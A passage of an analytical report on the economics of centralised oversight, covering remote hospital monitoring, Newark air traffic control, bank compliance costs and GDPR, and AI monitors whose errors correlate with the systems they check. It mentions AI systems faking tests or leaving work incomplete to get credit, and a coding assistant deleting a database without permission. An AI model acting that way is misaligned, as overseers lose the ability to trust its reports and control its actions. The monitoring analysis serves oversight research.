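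The clinic later claimed, according to The Hospitalist, that it had doubled the number of patients per technician while outcomes improved. This is more directly relevant to economies of scale than the 2016 study, but it relies on the clinic's own account.

### Newark's controllers in Philadelphia

Air traffic control can pool staff through remote towers, where controllers in a distant centre watch several airports through cameras. As with robotaxi agents, the saving comes from using controllers' idle time, which is longest at airports with few flights. But if one controller handles two airports at once, an emergency at one takes attention away from the other. Remote towers therefore suit airports with light traffic best.

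Approach controllers guide aircraft further from the airport, using radar and radio rather than a view of the runway, so it should matter less where they sit. In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) moved control of the airspace around Newark, a busy airport near New York, from Long Island to Philadelphia. FAA (2025) cites persistently low staffing and a low training success rate at the old facility. According to The Air Current, the Long Island facility had 61% of its maximum authorised staff before the transfer.

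On 28 April 2025, controllers in Philadelphia lost radar and radio contact with Newark's air traffic for 90 seconds. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers more than six nautical miles in that time, about twice the usual minimum distance between aircraft near an airport. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, attributes the blackout to a burnt copper wire. On 9 May both the primary and the backup communication systems failed. After a third outage on 11 May, the FAA ordered a 45-minute ground stop, according to a letter to the agency from Congresswoman Mikie Sherrill (2025). These were common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several systems at once.

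The first blackout also reduced staffing because some controllers took trauma leave, according to AIN's *Newark ATC Failures Led to Need for Controller Trauma Leave, FAA Says* (2025), and the airport had to cut its flight schedule. The Newark team was already small. The FAA counted 22 fully certified controllers and five fully certified supervisors that May, Michigan Public (2025) reports.

Newark is weaker evidence against pooling than it may seem, because a wire can burn at any facility and the transfer did not create a larger pool. Newark's controllers had shared a building with the teams for New York's other airports, and in Philadelphia they were set up as a separate area with its own certified staff. The FAA moved a specialist team without giving it many colleagues who could take over its work. The Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of the move in July 2025.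 David Shepardson of Reuters reports that it covers backup systems, staffing, training and the ability to keep operating through failures.

### Nuclear reactors under fewer owners

In American nuclear power, ownership became more concentrated while each reactor kept its own control room. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. The three largest owners came to control about a third of capacity. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) linked these changes to a 10% rise in operating performance, which came mainly from reactors spending less time shut down. They valued the gain at about $2.5 billion a year in their 2011 working paper.

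NBER's summary, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, reports similar gains across reactor types, manufacturers and ages, based on 40 years of data on individual reactors. It puts the gain at 10 percentage points, while the paper's abstract puts it at 10 percent. A reactor that had run at 80% of capacity would reach 90% by the summary's figure and 88% by the abstract's.

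It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from scale, because consolidation and competition arrived at the same time. A company that sells power at market prices loses money every day a reactor is shut, however many others it owns. A large owner may have an extra advantage if it can send an experienced maintenance crew from one plant to the next.

The study also does not show whether the reactors became safer. Output rises when a plant has fewer unexpected shutdowns, which would suggest good maintenance, but it also rises when an owner shortens outages by putting off inspections. Telling these two causes apart would require records of equipment failures, near misses and radiation exposure. Outside oversight did not become more concentrated as ownership did, because the same federal regulator and the same industry peer-inspection body covered the plants whoever owned them.

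### Local knowledge

People who work beside a patient or a colleague notice things that screens don't show. An ICU nurse may see that a patient looks worse than yesterday, or know that the ward where the patient should go next has no free bed. Pereira suggests that a remote doctor who connects once a day may miss problems with communication and the flow of care, such as the missing bed. Good working relationships can make up for some of this loss. *Communication and role clarity inform TeleICU use*, based on interviews with 19 bedside and 13 remote nurses in an established programme, reports that use of the remote service was uneven when communication was poor or roles were unclear.

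The FAA tried to keep local knowledge by requiring 17 controllers who had it to transfer to Philadelphia. Newsday reports that the controllers' union opposed the plan and predicted that it would make staffing worse. Controllers also told CBS News that safety is stronger when teams work under one roof. Controllers in the same room can speak directly to colleagues who handle neighbouring airspace, whereas a phone call takes seconds that may matter.

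In Cleveland, central monitoring still left work for ward staff. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* reports that about 42% of the central unit's notifications concerned detached electrodes, lost signals and similar faults, or about seven a day for each nursing unit. A technician in the central unit can see that a signal has been lost, but someone on the ward has to reattach the electrode. A cost comparison that counts only the technicians' wages would leave out the ward staff's time.

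### Watching AI from one room

Cleveland's technicians had a signal that contained most of what they needed for their narrow task. Central monitoring of AI can work similarly when a fault is visible in the system's outputs or logs, for example when a coding assistant deletes a database without permission. It will miss faults that depend on local facts. If an AI tool writes up a medical appointment and leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned aloud, the note may look perfect to a remote checker, but the doctor who was in the room is much more likely to catch the omission.

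The technicians could also summon an emergency team. Such procedures matter a great deal. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* cites an analysis in which nearly all the telemetry incidents that ended in death or severe temporary harm involved human or procedural failures. With AI, a central team can often act directly, since software can block an output faster than a nurse can reach a bed. But the team needs the customer's permission, and under the EU AI Act the deployer keeps its own oversight duties. A remote service that may only advise could make no measurable difference, as happened in TELESCOPE even though the intensivists' advice was mostly accepted.

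Cleveland's way of choosing which cases to watch applies less well to AI. Its list was based on cardiology guidelines from 2004, but many uses of AI are too new for anyone to know which cases are safe to leave unwatched. People who misuse an AI model can also word their requests to look harmless, a problem that doesn't arise when monitoring patients' hearts.

AI monitoring has much the same need for independent backups, since a monitoring service and its backup may share a network line or a cloud provider. Unlike aircraft, many AI systems can stop when monitoring fails, but their operators have to build in that response and accept the interruption in service.

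Hospitals could judge these programmes because deaths and days in intensive care are easy to count. Many harms from AI, such as a bad answer that a user believes, never appear in the AI company's records. A company could move its human reviewers to one central team, catch half as many faults as before and see no change in its complaint figures. To measure the effect of the move, it could plant known faults among the real cases before and after, and compare how many the reviewers catch.

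## Can AI do the checking without loss?

People staffed the central rooms in Cleveland and Philadelphia, so more work there eventually meant more wages. Automated oversight has much larger economies of scale. A software check costs about a cent in the running example. When demand surges, an operator can start more copies of the checker, which avoids queues like the one that stranded Waymo's cars. The saving comes without loss only if the software catches the faults a person would have caught. Whether it does depends on the task and on whether the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

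### Where the advantage of scale comes from

A monitor is software that reads an AI system's outputs or actions and flags any that look wrong. Engineers build it once, so its fixed cost spreads over every task, as in the earlier cost table.

The cost of checking during training is spread over even more tasks. While a developer trains a model, people and other AI models score its answers, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to fit the scores. Every later copy has these adjusted parameters. If a developer spends $10 million on this checking and customers then run 10 billion tasks, it costs a tenth of a cent per task. Small deployers benefit too, since they buy the same model as everyone else. But every copy also has any flaw that the checkers missed. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that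 such a flaw may go undetected and is expensive to fix, because the developer has to retrain the model.

Large operators also see rare failures sooner. Suppose a system fails once in every million tasks.

| | 100,000 tasks a month | 1 billion tasks a month |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a month | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Average wait for one failure | 10 months | 43 minutes |
| Time to collect 100 failures | 83 years | 3 days |
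| Failure-free running needed to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million | 30 months | About 2 hours |

The last row assumes three million tasks without a failure, because a system that fails once per million tasks has about a 5% chance of completing that many without failing. The third row matters most for automated oversight, because engineers need examples of a fault to train a monitor and others to test it. The smaller operator will never collect 100 examples from its own work.

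The large operator learns in less time than the small one, but not with less harm. Both meet their first failure after about a million tasks. If each then takes a week to find and fix the cause, the large operator will have about another 230 failures in that week, and the small one will probably have none. Neither learns from wrong answers that users believe. A billion tasks of many kinds may also include only a few thousand of the kind a particular hospital cares about.

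### A model of the cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers the most detailed economic model of this problem. It argues that as AI makes work cheap, people's capacity to check it becomes the scarce resource.

Their model ranks all tasks from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1) and gives each task two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

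K stands for computing power and the knowledge that AI systems can use. The cost to verify is the cost of having a person check the result. It rises with the expert's wage, w, and with t, the time before anyone can tell whether the work was good, and it falls with the expert's experience, S. The time t can range from milliseconds for a coding error caught by a compiler to years for a venture capital investment.

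Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the wage, and they can afford to check the work when verifying it costs less than a budget B. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

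The verifiable share is the fraction of all tasks in the safe industrial zone. Suppose people can afford to check 60% of tasks, spread evenly between easy and hard ones. When AI can cheaply do 30% of all tasks, 18% are in the safe zone and 12% are in the risk zone. When AI can cheaply do all tasks, 60% are in the safe zone and 40% are in the risk zone. Unchecked work more than triples, although people are as good at checking as before.

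Several results follow algebraically from the formulas. As K grows, the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply approaches 100%, but the verifiable share cannot exceed the share that people can afford to check. People's experience settles at a level proportional to the time they spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If AI takes on half of their routine work and they don't increase deliberate practice, experience eventually halves and each check costs twice as much. Stricter liability raises B and better monitoring tools shorten t. Both increase the share of tasks that people can afford to check.

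These results depend on the core model's assumption that only people do the checking, so more computing power makes the work cheaper but not the checks. When Catalini and colleagues let AI do the checking, its cost also falls as K grows, and the verifiable share appears to rise. They argue that this apparent rise gives false confidence, because the AI checker shares blind spots with the system it checks.

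They represent the shared blind spots by a penalty, κ, which multiplies the rate at which AI systems drift away from what people want. In the model, alignment (the degree to which AI does what people intend, from 0 to 1) settles at:

alignment = T / (T + κηg)

Here T is the time people spend on oversight, η is how readily systems drift, and g is the gap between the share of tasks that AI can do and the share that people can check. Without AI checkers, κ is 1, and alignment settles at 0.56 if T = 0.5, η = 1 and g = 0.4. If AI checkers leave the true gap unchanged and κ is 10, alignment settles at 0.11.

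Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty is much larger than 1, rather than deriving it or estimating it from data, and they leave the full mathematics of this part for a later version of the paper. If AI checkers narrowed the gap from 0.4 to 0.1, the drift term would change from 0.4 to 0.1κ, so alignment would get worse only if κ were above 4. The false-confidence argument is therefore a plausible hypothesis about shared errors that needs measurements to support it.

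Catalini and colleagues also predict that a platform that has settled many disputes will judge new cases more cheaply, because it can draw on a library of precedents. For example, a payments company with years of fraud cases can classify an odd transaction faster than a newcomer. They call this a "compliance economy of scale" and expect it to hold only while the platform can keep fake activity out of its records. They also expect the best expert checkers to gather in a few firms with enough capital to insure AI's work. Both predictions rest on assumptions about how costs behave. They say open-weight models counteract these effects by letting outside researchers find faults and share tools, which lowers the cost of checking for everyone.

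### When two checkers miss the same fault

An operator that worries about a checker's mistakes can add a second checker. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults. If each misses a share p of all faults, and their misses have correlation ρ, then:

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If ρ = 0, the misses are independent, so the chance that both checkers miss is the product of their individual chances of missing. If ρ = 1, the second checker misses everything the first one missed.

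| Correlation ρ | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

The earlier example had 100,000 harmful cases in a billion tasks. A checker that misses 10% of them lets 10,000 through. Adding a second checker at a cent a task costs another $10 million. If the two checkers' errors are independent, the second stops 9,000 of those 10,000 cases, at about $1,100 each. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, it stops only 4,500, at about $2,200 each. If ρ is 1, it stops none.

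An engineer who assumes that two checkers err independently, when their errors are in fact correlated, will underestimate how often both miss the same problem, and the underestimate is proportionally larger for more accurate checkers. A correlation of 0.1 roughly doubles the joint misses of two checkers that each miss 10% of problems, but it multiplies the joint misses by eleven if each checker misses 1%.

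Checking more tasks doesn't remove a checker's blind spots. If a large operator runs one checker over a billion tasks, any fault in its blind spots will pass every time. This is a common-cause failure, like the burnt wire at Newark, but it is harder to notice because no screens go dark.

An operator can estimate ρ by planting known faults. If it plants 1,000 faults and each of two checkers misses 100, including 55 that both miss, then ρ is 0.5. The estimate holds only for faults like the planted ones.

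### How alike are language models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured a related quantity, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. It used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on Helm, which Stanford runs, the average was 60%, while random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the figures for 349 models were 42% and 13%.

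Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But accurate models tended to share errors even when their companies and designs differed. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong. So an operator can't assume that buying its checker from a second supplier makes the errors independent.

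These percentages are agreement rates, which measure how often two models make the same mistake when both fail, whereas the correlation ρ measures how often they fail on the same question. The agreement rate matters when a checker works out its own answer and compares it with the one it is checking, because it then misses an error only if both models made the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. They recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model against known answers, which adds a set-up cost for every system the operator wants to check.

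*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI judges on the answers of 39 models. Judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, and some of this favouritism remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. In one case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. The Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

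The similarity measure in that paper is closer to the formula. It compares two models' rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance, given their accuracy. When results are simply right or wrong and both models have the same error rate, the measure equals ρ. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability. Goel and colleagues see a danger in this trend because people will rely more on AI checkers as AI mistakes become harder to spot, and the checkers will be more likely to share those mistakes.

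They also studied checking during training, using a small model to label the examples that a larger one learned from. The larger model improved more when the two had made different mistakes beforehand. Diversity therefore seems useful during training as well as afterwards, though a correlation across 12 pairs of small models can't establish that it caused the improvement.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent study in a narrow field, put legal questions to a group of models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

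All 15 models therefore failed together on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 60. Suppose the best model was wrong 9.5% of the time and each of the others was wrong half the time. If their errors were independent, all 15 would fail together on about one question in 170,000. The errors are far from independent.

Some of the agreement in these studies could come from mistakes in the answer keys, because models that know the right answer will agree on an option the key marks wrong. The 2025 studies also cover models that are now old, and all three use exam-style questions. A monitor that reads a coding assistant's logs does a different task, so its ρ could be higher or lower. Still, the evidence is strong enough to reject independence as the default assumption. It also gives some support to the claim about false confidence, but not to any particular size of κ.

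### Human review when the volume rises

Automated oversight should be compared with human review as it is actually done, which may be much less careful than the review described in law or company policy. The best evidence comes from software development, where programmers submit changes as "pull requests" that colleagues traditionally read before the changes become part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. They had nearly reached that target after ten months. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

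| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | Baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | Baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give.

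Quality did not visibly suffer. The company accepted about the same proportion of changes as before, and the proportion it later had to undo fell slightly. This is the most encouraging evidence for automated review in practice, but the measures are crude. A more lenient review process would also keep the acceptance rate steady, and a security hole may stay hidden for years before anyone undoes the change that caused it. The researchers conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They studied a single company with generous AI budgets and did not assign developers to AI tools at random, so the study can't show what would have happened if people had read every change.

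The decline is less uniform in open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues examined code reviews at 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for those with such signs was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very busy contributors account for the gap. The lowest rates were for 42 accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' work in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026, or about 40% counting only projects active throughout. The researchers defined these accounts by volume rather than by AI use, so volume may explain the loss of review better than AI authorship does.

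Staff at AI developers describe the same change. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code any more. An experienced engineer could still understand almost any single code change in a few hours, but there are too many changes to spend that long on each. Bodkin and colleagues therefore expect the volume of AI's work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't follow.

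An AI reviewer with known blind spots may well be an improvement if the realistic alternative is a person who approves the code without comment. Much more is lost when it replaces a colleague who would have read the code and asked what it was for.

### Choosing what people should check

An operator can let AI handle most cases and send the rest to people. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, tested this approach on audits of patient records. An AI agent answered questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. It also stated how confident it was, and a rule was used to decide which answers should go to a clinician.

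Working alone, two agents answered 72.8% and 72.5% of cases correctly. To qualify at a reliability of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%, a difference of 96,000 reviews at a million cases a year. Accuracy is thus a poor guide to how much human review an agent needs, which also depends on how well its uncertainty estimates match its errors. When an agent is confident in a wrong answer, no human is alerted to the error, as when a robotaxi fails to request help.

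Random human reviews can find errors the checker makes confidently. In the example of a billion tasks with 100,000 harmful cases, a checker that misses 10% of them leaves about one harmful case in every 100,000 tasks it approves. If people review a random million of the approved tasks at $2 each, they should find about ten missed cases, enough for a rough estimate of the checker's miss rate. This costs $2 million, or a fifth of a cent per task. An operator with 10 million tasks needs the same million reviews to find ten missed cases, at a cost of 20 cents per task.

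The number of tasks humans must check to measure how often an automated checker misses faults depends on how rare those misses are, and hardly at all on the size of the operation. The cost of this measurement is therefore roughly fixed, whereas the cost of having humans check every task grows with the number of tasks. A large operator can afford to find out how good its checker is, while a small one may have to trust the supplier. Both can test the checker more cheaply by planting faults, but this reveals little about faults that nobody has thought of.

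Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of sample for AI developers. Auditors would select an important piece of research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the developer would have to pause that work and any release that depended on it until they could. Such an audit checks whether human oversight still exists, which auditors can't tell from the number of approvals. The proposal is untested, and a team could understand its work and still overlook a fault.

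### Which tasks lose little, and which lose much

Automated checking loses least when the checker has a source of truth other than another model's opinion. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein folding as cases where people can confirm a result without understanding how the AI found it. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured the loss comparably across these tasks.

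| Task | Automated check | Likely loss compared with a careful person |
|---|---|---|
| Proof written in a formal language | A program that checks each step | Very small, if the theorem is the one people wanted |
| Blocking a forbidden action, such as deleting a database | A fixed rule | Small, if the rule covers every route to the action |
| Routine change to software | Tests and an AI reviewer | Small for faults that the tests cover, larger for misunderstood requirements |
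| Legal question with no quick test | A second language model | Considerable, because models often share wrong answers |
| Note of a medical appointment | A model that reads only the note | Large for anything the note leaves out |
| Business strategy | Early sales figures | Large, because the real result may take years |

Tests protect software only if the AI system can't tamper with them. Bodkin and colleagues list faked tests and incomplete work among the known ways AI systems get credit for tasks they haven't done. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the tests where the AI can't change them, and by having a person write down what the software should do before the AI writes any code.

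The loss can also change when the checker gets better information. A model that checks a medical note against a recording of the appointment may catch a missing allergy more reliably than a tired doctor, but it could mishear the drug's name in the same way as the model that wrote the note.

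## Do compliance costs favour large firms in banking, data protection and online content?

If a law requires companies to monitor their AI systems, a small company may pay more to comply, per unit of business, than a large rival does. This cost disadvantage changes the structure of the market only if firms close, merge or never start, and their customers end up with fewer suppliers. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so the best evidence on whether this happens comes from older rules on banking, personal data and copyright.

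### Compliance work across the US economy

Firms that dislike a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, avoided this problem by estimating compliance costs from the jobs firms pay for. They rated 19,636 tasks in O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up each occupation, by how closely each task relates to regulation. They used the ratings to calculate the share of each occupation's work that is regulatory, then applied these shares to wages in a federal survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014.

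Suppose a clinic with a $10 million wage bill pays $100,000 to a compliance officer who does only regulatory work, and $1 million to nurses who spend 5% of their effort on regulatory tasks. If nobody else does such work, the clinic's regulatory labour costs $150,000, or 1.5% of wages. The average American firm spent 1.34% of wages on such labour by the study's narrowest definition and 3.33% by its broadest, which includes tax compliance.

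The measure seems to follow changes in the law. It rose sharply at credit card issuers after a 2009 act restricted their fees, but stayed flat at other lenders. It fell in oil and gas extraction after a 2005 act exempted the industry from some environmental rules. A rival measure, which counts restrictive words in regulations, rose after that exemption.

The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with size until a firm has about 500 employees, then falls. On average, it is 47% higher at mid-sized firms than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. This implies that the share is about 25% higher at the largest firms than at the smallest, contrary to the usual complaint that compliance weighs most heavily on small firms.

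Exemptions explain most of the rise in the compliance burden between the smallest firms and those with about 500 employees. Many rules apply only above a certain number of employees, but small firms could also benefit from lighter inspection. To separate these effects, Trebbi and colleagues classified tasks by whether firms did more of them when agencies added rules or when agencies hired more enforcement staff. Tasks that respond to new rules accounted for 97% of the rise, so lighter inspection seems to matter little.

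Economies of scale help to explain the decline. Larger firms give more of their compliance work to specialists, whose share of it almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000. In 14 million job advertisements, mid-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than small or large firms did, even within the same occupation, so the peak is not just a result of the kinds of staff they hire.

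An exemption can therefore move a cost disadvantage to firms that are just too large to qualify. A company with 40 employees may be better off than a very large firm, while one with 400 has to follow most of the rules that apply to very large firms without having their compliance departments.

The study probably understates compliance costs for new firms. It leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, and fees to outside lawyers and accountants. In surveys cited by Trebbi and colleagues, outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a ten-person firm with no compliance officer is likely to depend on them more. The study also covers only existing firms, so its payroll data would not include any competitors that a rule deterred from starting.

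### What small banks pay

Banking looks different, at least among small banks. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016), by Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Clark Neely, uses a survey of community banks, defined as banks with less than $10 billion in assets. It compares what 469 banks spent on compliance in 2014 with their total non-interest expenses.

| | Banks with assets under $100 million | Banks with assets of $1 billion to $10 billion |
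|---|---|---|
| Average compliance cost | $163,800 | $1.8 million |
| Compliance as a share of overhead | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| Compliance staff alone as a share of overhead | 5.3% | 1.8% |

On these averages, the larger banks had about 33 times the overhead of the smallest but only 11 times the compliance cost. A straight line through the two points gives a fixed cost of about $113,000 a year plus 2.7% of overhead. That fixed cost is roughly 70% of the small bank's compliance bill and 6% of the larger bank's. On the same line, a bank with $10 million of overhead would spend 3.8% of it on compliance, so most of the disadvantage would disappear while a bank was still quite small. But two points can't show whether the relationship is actually linear.

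Dahl, Meyer and Neely tested whether larger banks spend proportionally less on compliance because they comply less well. They used confidential ratings in which bank examiners judge how well managers control risk and follow the law. Larger banks did no worse, and top ratings tended to be more common among them. This is some evidence that compliance can become cheaper with scale without becoming less effective.

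The costs are the banks' own estimates, and small banks that want lighter rules have an incentive to report high ones. The size of the gap also varies between samples. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents state regulators and helps to run the survey, summarises a later analysis of more than 1,000 responses from 2014 to 2016 in *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*. Compliance took nearly 10% of overhead at the smallest banks and just over 5% at the $1 billion to $10 billion banks, so the smallest banks' share was about double, rather than triple.

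Newer surveys show that the gap has persisted. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) compares the smallest 25% of responding banks with the largest 25% in each year from 2015 to 2024. The table gives the range of yearly averages, using the rounded figures from Siems and Ross's *Too Small to Scale*.

| Type of spending | Share due to compliance, smallest quarter of banks | Share due to compliance, largest quarter |
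|---|---|---|
| Staff | 11% to 15.5% | 6% to 10% |
| Data processing | 16.5% to 22% | 10% to 14% |
| Consulting | 50% to 64% | 19% to 30% |
| Legal | 17% to 31% | 14% to 21% |

The gap in staff costs was statistically significant in all ten years. Only legal costs showed no consistent difference, perhaps because banks buy legal advice by the hour and smaller banks need fewer hours.

The largest quarter of banks in the surveys had a lower limit of $922 million in assets in 2024, so it consists mostly of modest banks and can't show whether giant banks have a further advantage. Giant banks may not have one, because some of the strictest capital rules apply only to large bank holding companies. In a 2014 letter quoted by Trebbi and colleagues, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive expected the bank to have added 13,000 employees for regulation, compliance and control in three years.

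### Why small banks disappear

Cutting compliance costs from 8.7% of overhead to 2.9% would save a bank in the smallest group about $109,000 a year. A bank that earns $800,000 a year can absorb that extra cost, but one that would otherwise earn $80,000 would make a loss.

R Street, an American think tank, argues in its commentary *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent* that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, accelerated the loss of small banks. It notes that the number of community banks fell from 6,802 in 2012 to 4,750 in 2019. The number had already been falling for decades, but Siems and Ross find that the decline sped up after 2010. They consider regulation a significant contributor, though they acknowledge that their survey shows only correlation.

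The best counter-evidence comes from the fall in new bank openings, from well over 100 a year before the financial crisis to less than one a year after it. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014) modelled decisions to open banks between 1976 and 2013. They estimated that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because a weak economy and low interest rates had made banking less profitable.

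If those were the main causes, more new banks should have opened when conditions improved. The Kansas City Fed points out that new banks remained scarce over the following decade despite a stronger economy and higher interest rates. This weakens the case for a purely economic explanation but doesn't show that regulation was responsible. The cost of technology, for example, may also have deterred founders.

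Small banks would be at a disadvantage even without compliance costs. According to Mary Bongers of the Kansas City Fed, median overhead in 2025 was 2.68% of assets at banks with less than $250 million and 2.28% at banks with more than $10 billion. If compliance still made up 8.7% of overhead at the small banks and 2.9% at the large ones, it would account for about 0.17 of the 0.40-percentage-point gap. This estimate is very rough because it mixes different years and size groups, but it suggests that other costs account for more than half of the gap.

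Bankers give mixed reasons for selling. Banking Exchange, a trade publication, reports on a study in which 85% of bankers called regulatory costs important when they considered offers for their banks. In the survey of 268 banks published by CSBS (2025), the share that had received and seriously considered an offer doubled in a year to 12%, and their main reason was that they could not achieve economies of scale. In the same survey, regulation fell from a tie for first to sixth among bankers' external risks. Interest in selling rose while concern about regulation fell, which is hard to explain if compliance costs are the main cause of mergers.

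### Websites after the GDPR

Small firms can also lose customers who think a large supplier is legally safer. This may have happened after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, became enforceable on 25 May 2018. The law limits how organisations collect and share personal data, and fines can reach 4% of a company's global revenue.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, video hosting and visitor statistics. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors directly, so software can record which ones a site uses. Throughout 2018, the researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to come from a user in France.

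One week after the deadline, websites used 15% fewer vendors, and three-quarters of the drop came within a two-day window around the deadline. Concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mainly because Google's and Facebook's services gained market share.

A standard way to measure concentration is to square each firm's percentage market share and add the results. Suppose four vendors share 100 contracts, and websites then cancel 15 of them.

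| Vendor | Contracts before | Contracts after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 39 | 40% | 46% |
| B | 30 | 28 | 30% | 33% |
| C | 20 | 15 | 20% | 18% |
| D | 10 | 3 | 10% | 4% |
| Sum of squared shares | | | 3,000 | About 3,510 |

The index in this invented market rises by 17%, although vendor A also loses a contract. Concentration can therefore rise without the largest firms growing, if they lose less business than the others.

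R Street cites the 17% rise as proof of immediate consolidation but omits what happened next. By the end of 2018, both total vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. Advertising was an exception:

| Change from before the GDPR | After one week | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | About 0% |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | About 0% |
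| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

The recovery is good evidence against the claim that the GDPR permanently concentrated this market. But vendor use had been growing for years, so even after returning to its old level, it may still be lower than it would have been without the law. The GDPR affected websites so widely that there is no clean control group to settle this.

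Enforcement was also weak. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have brought vendors back after seeing others ignore the rules without penalty. Regulators paid most attention to advertising, where the change lasted longest. This fits the idea that firmer enforcement would have kept concentration higher, but one category is not enough evidence to prove it.

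Johnson and colleagues also found that the rise in concentration did not depend on whether websites asked for consent. This casts doubt on R Street's explanation for the advantage of large firms, which is that users are more willing to let well-known platforms use their data. The rise seems to have come from the websites' own choice of vendors, which may reflect better products as well as lower legal risk.

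Evidence on profits suggests that small firms were hit harder. R Street reports, second-hand, that profits fell by 12% at small IT firms after the GDPR and by 4.6% at large ones. Compliance costs may not explain the whole difference, since a firm can also lose income when it collects less data. The figures also don't show that small firms left the market, since a firm whose annual profit falls from $1 million to $880,000 has less to invest but still has good reason to stay open.

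The law also created business for some vendors. Use of privacy-related services, which help websites request consent and meet other duties, more than doubled in 2018. This suggests that many websites bought help with compliance instead of building everything themselves.

### Copyright and Content ID

Online platforms face a different cost, because their users can upload copyrighted material faster than staff can review it. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform can avoid liability for its users' uploads if it meets conditions that include promptly removing material when a copyright owner sends a valid notice. The platform doesn't have to check uploads in advance, but it does have to deal with each notice, so its costs grow with the number of notices.

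In an early conference draft, *Taking Scale Seriously in Robotics and A.I. Law*, McKenna and Hartzog (2023) argue that large numbers of notices give platforms a strong incentive to automate. YouTube did so in 2007 with Content ID. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their songs and films, and the software compares uploads with them. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience or take its advertising income.

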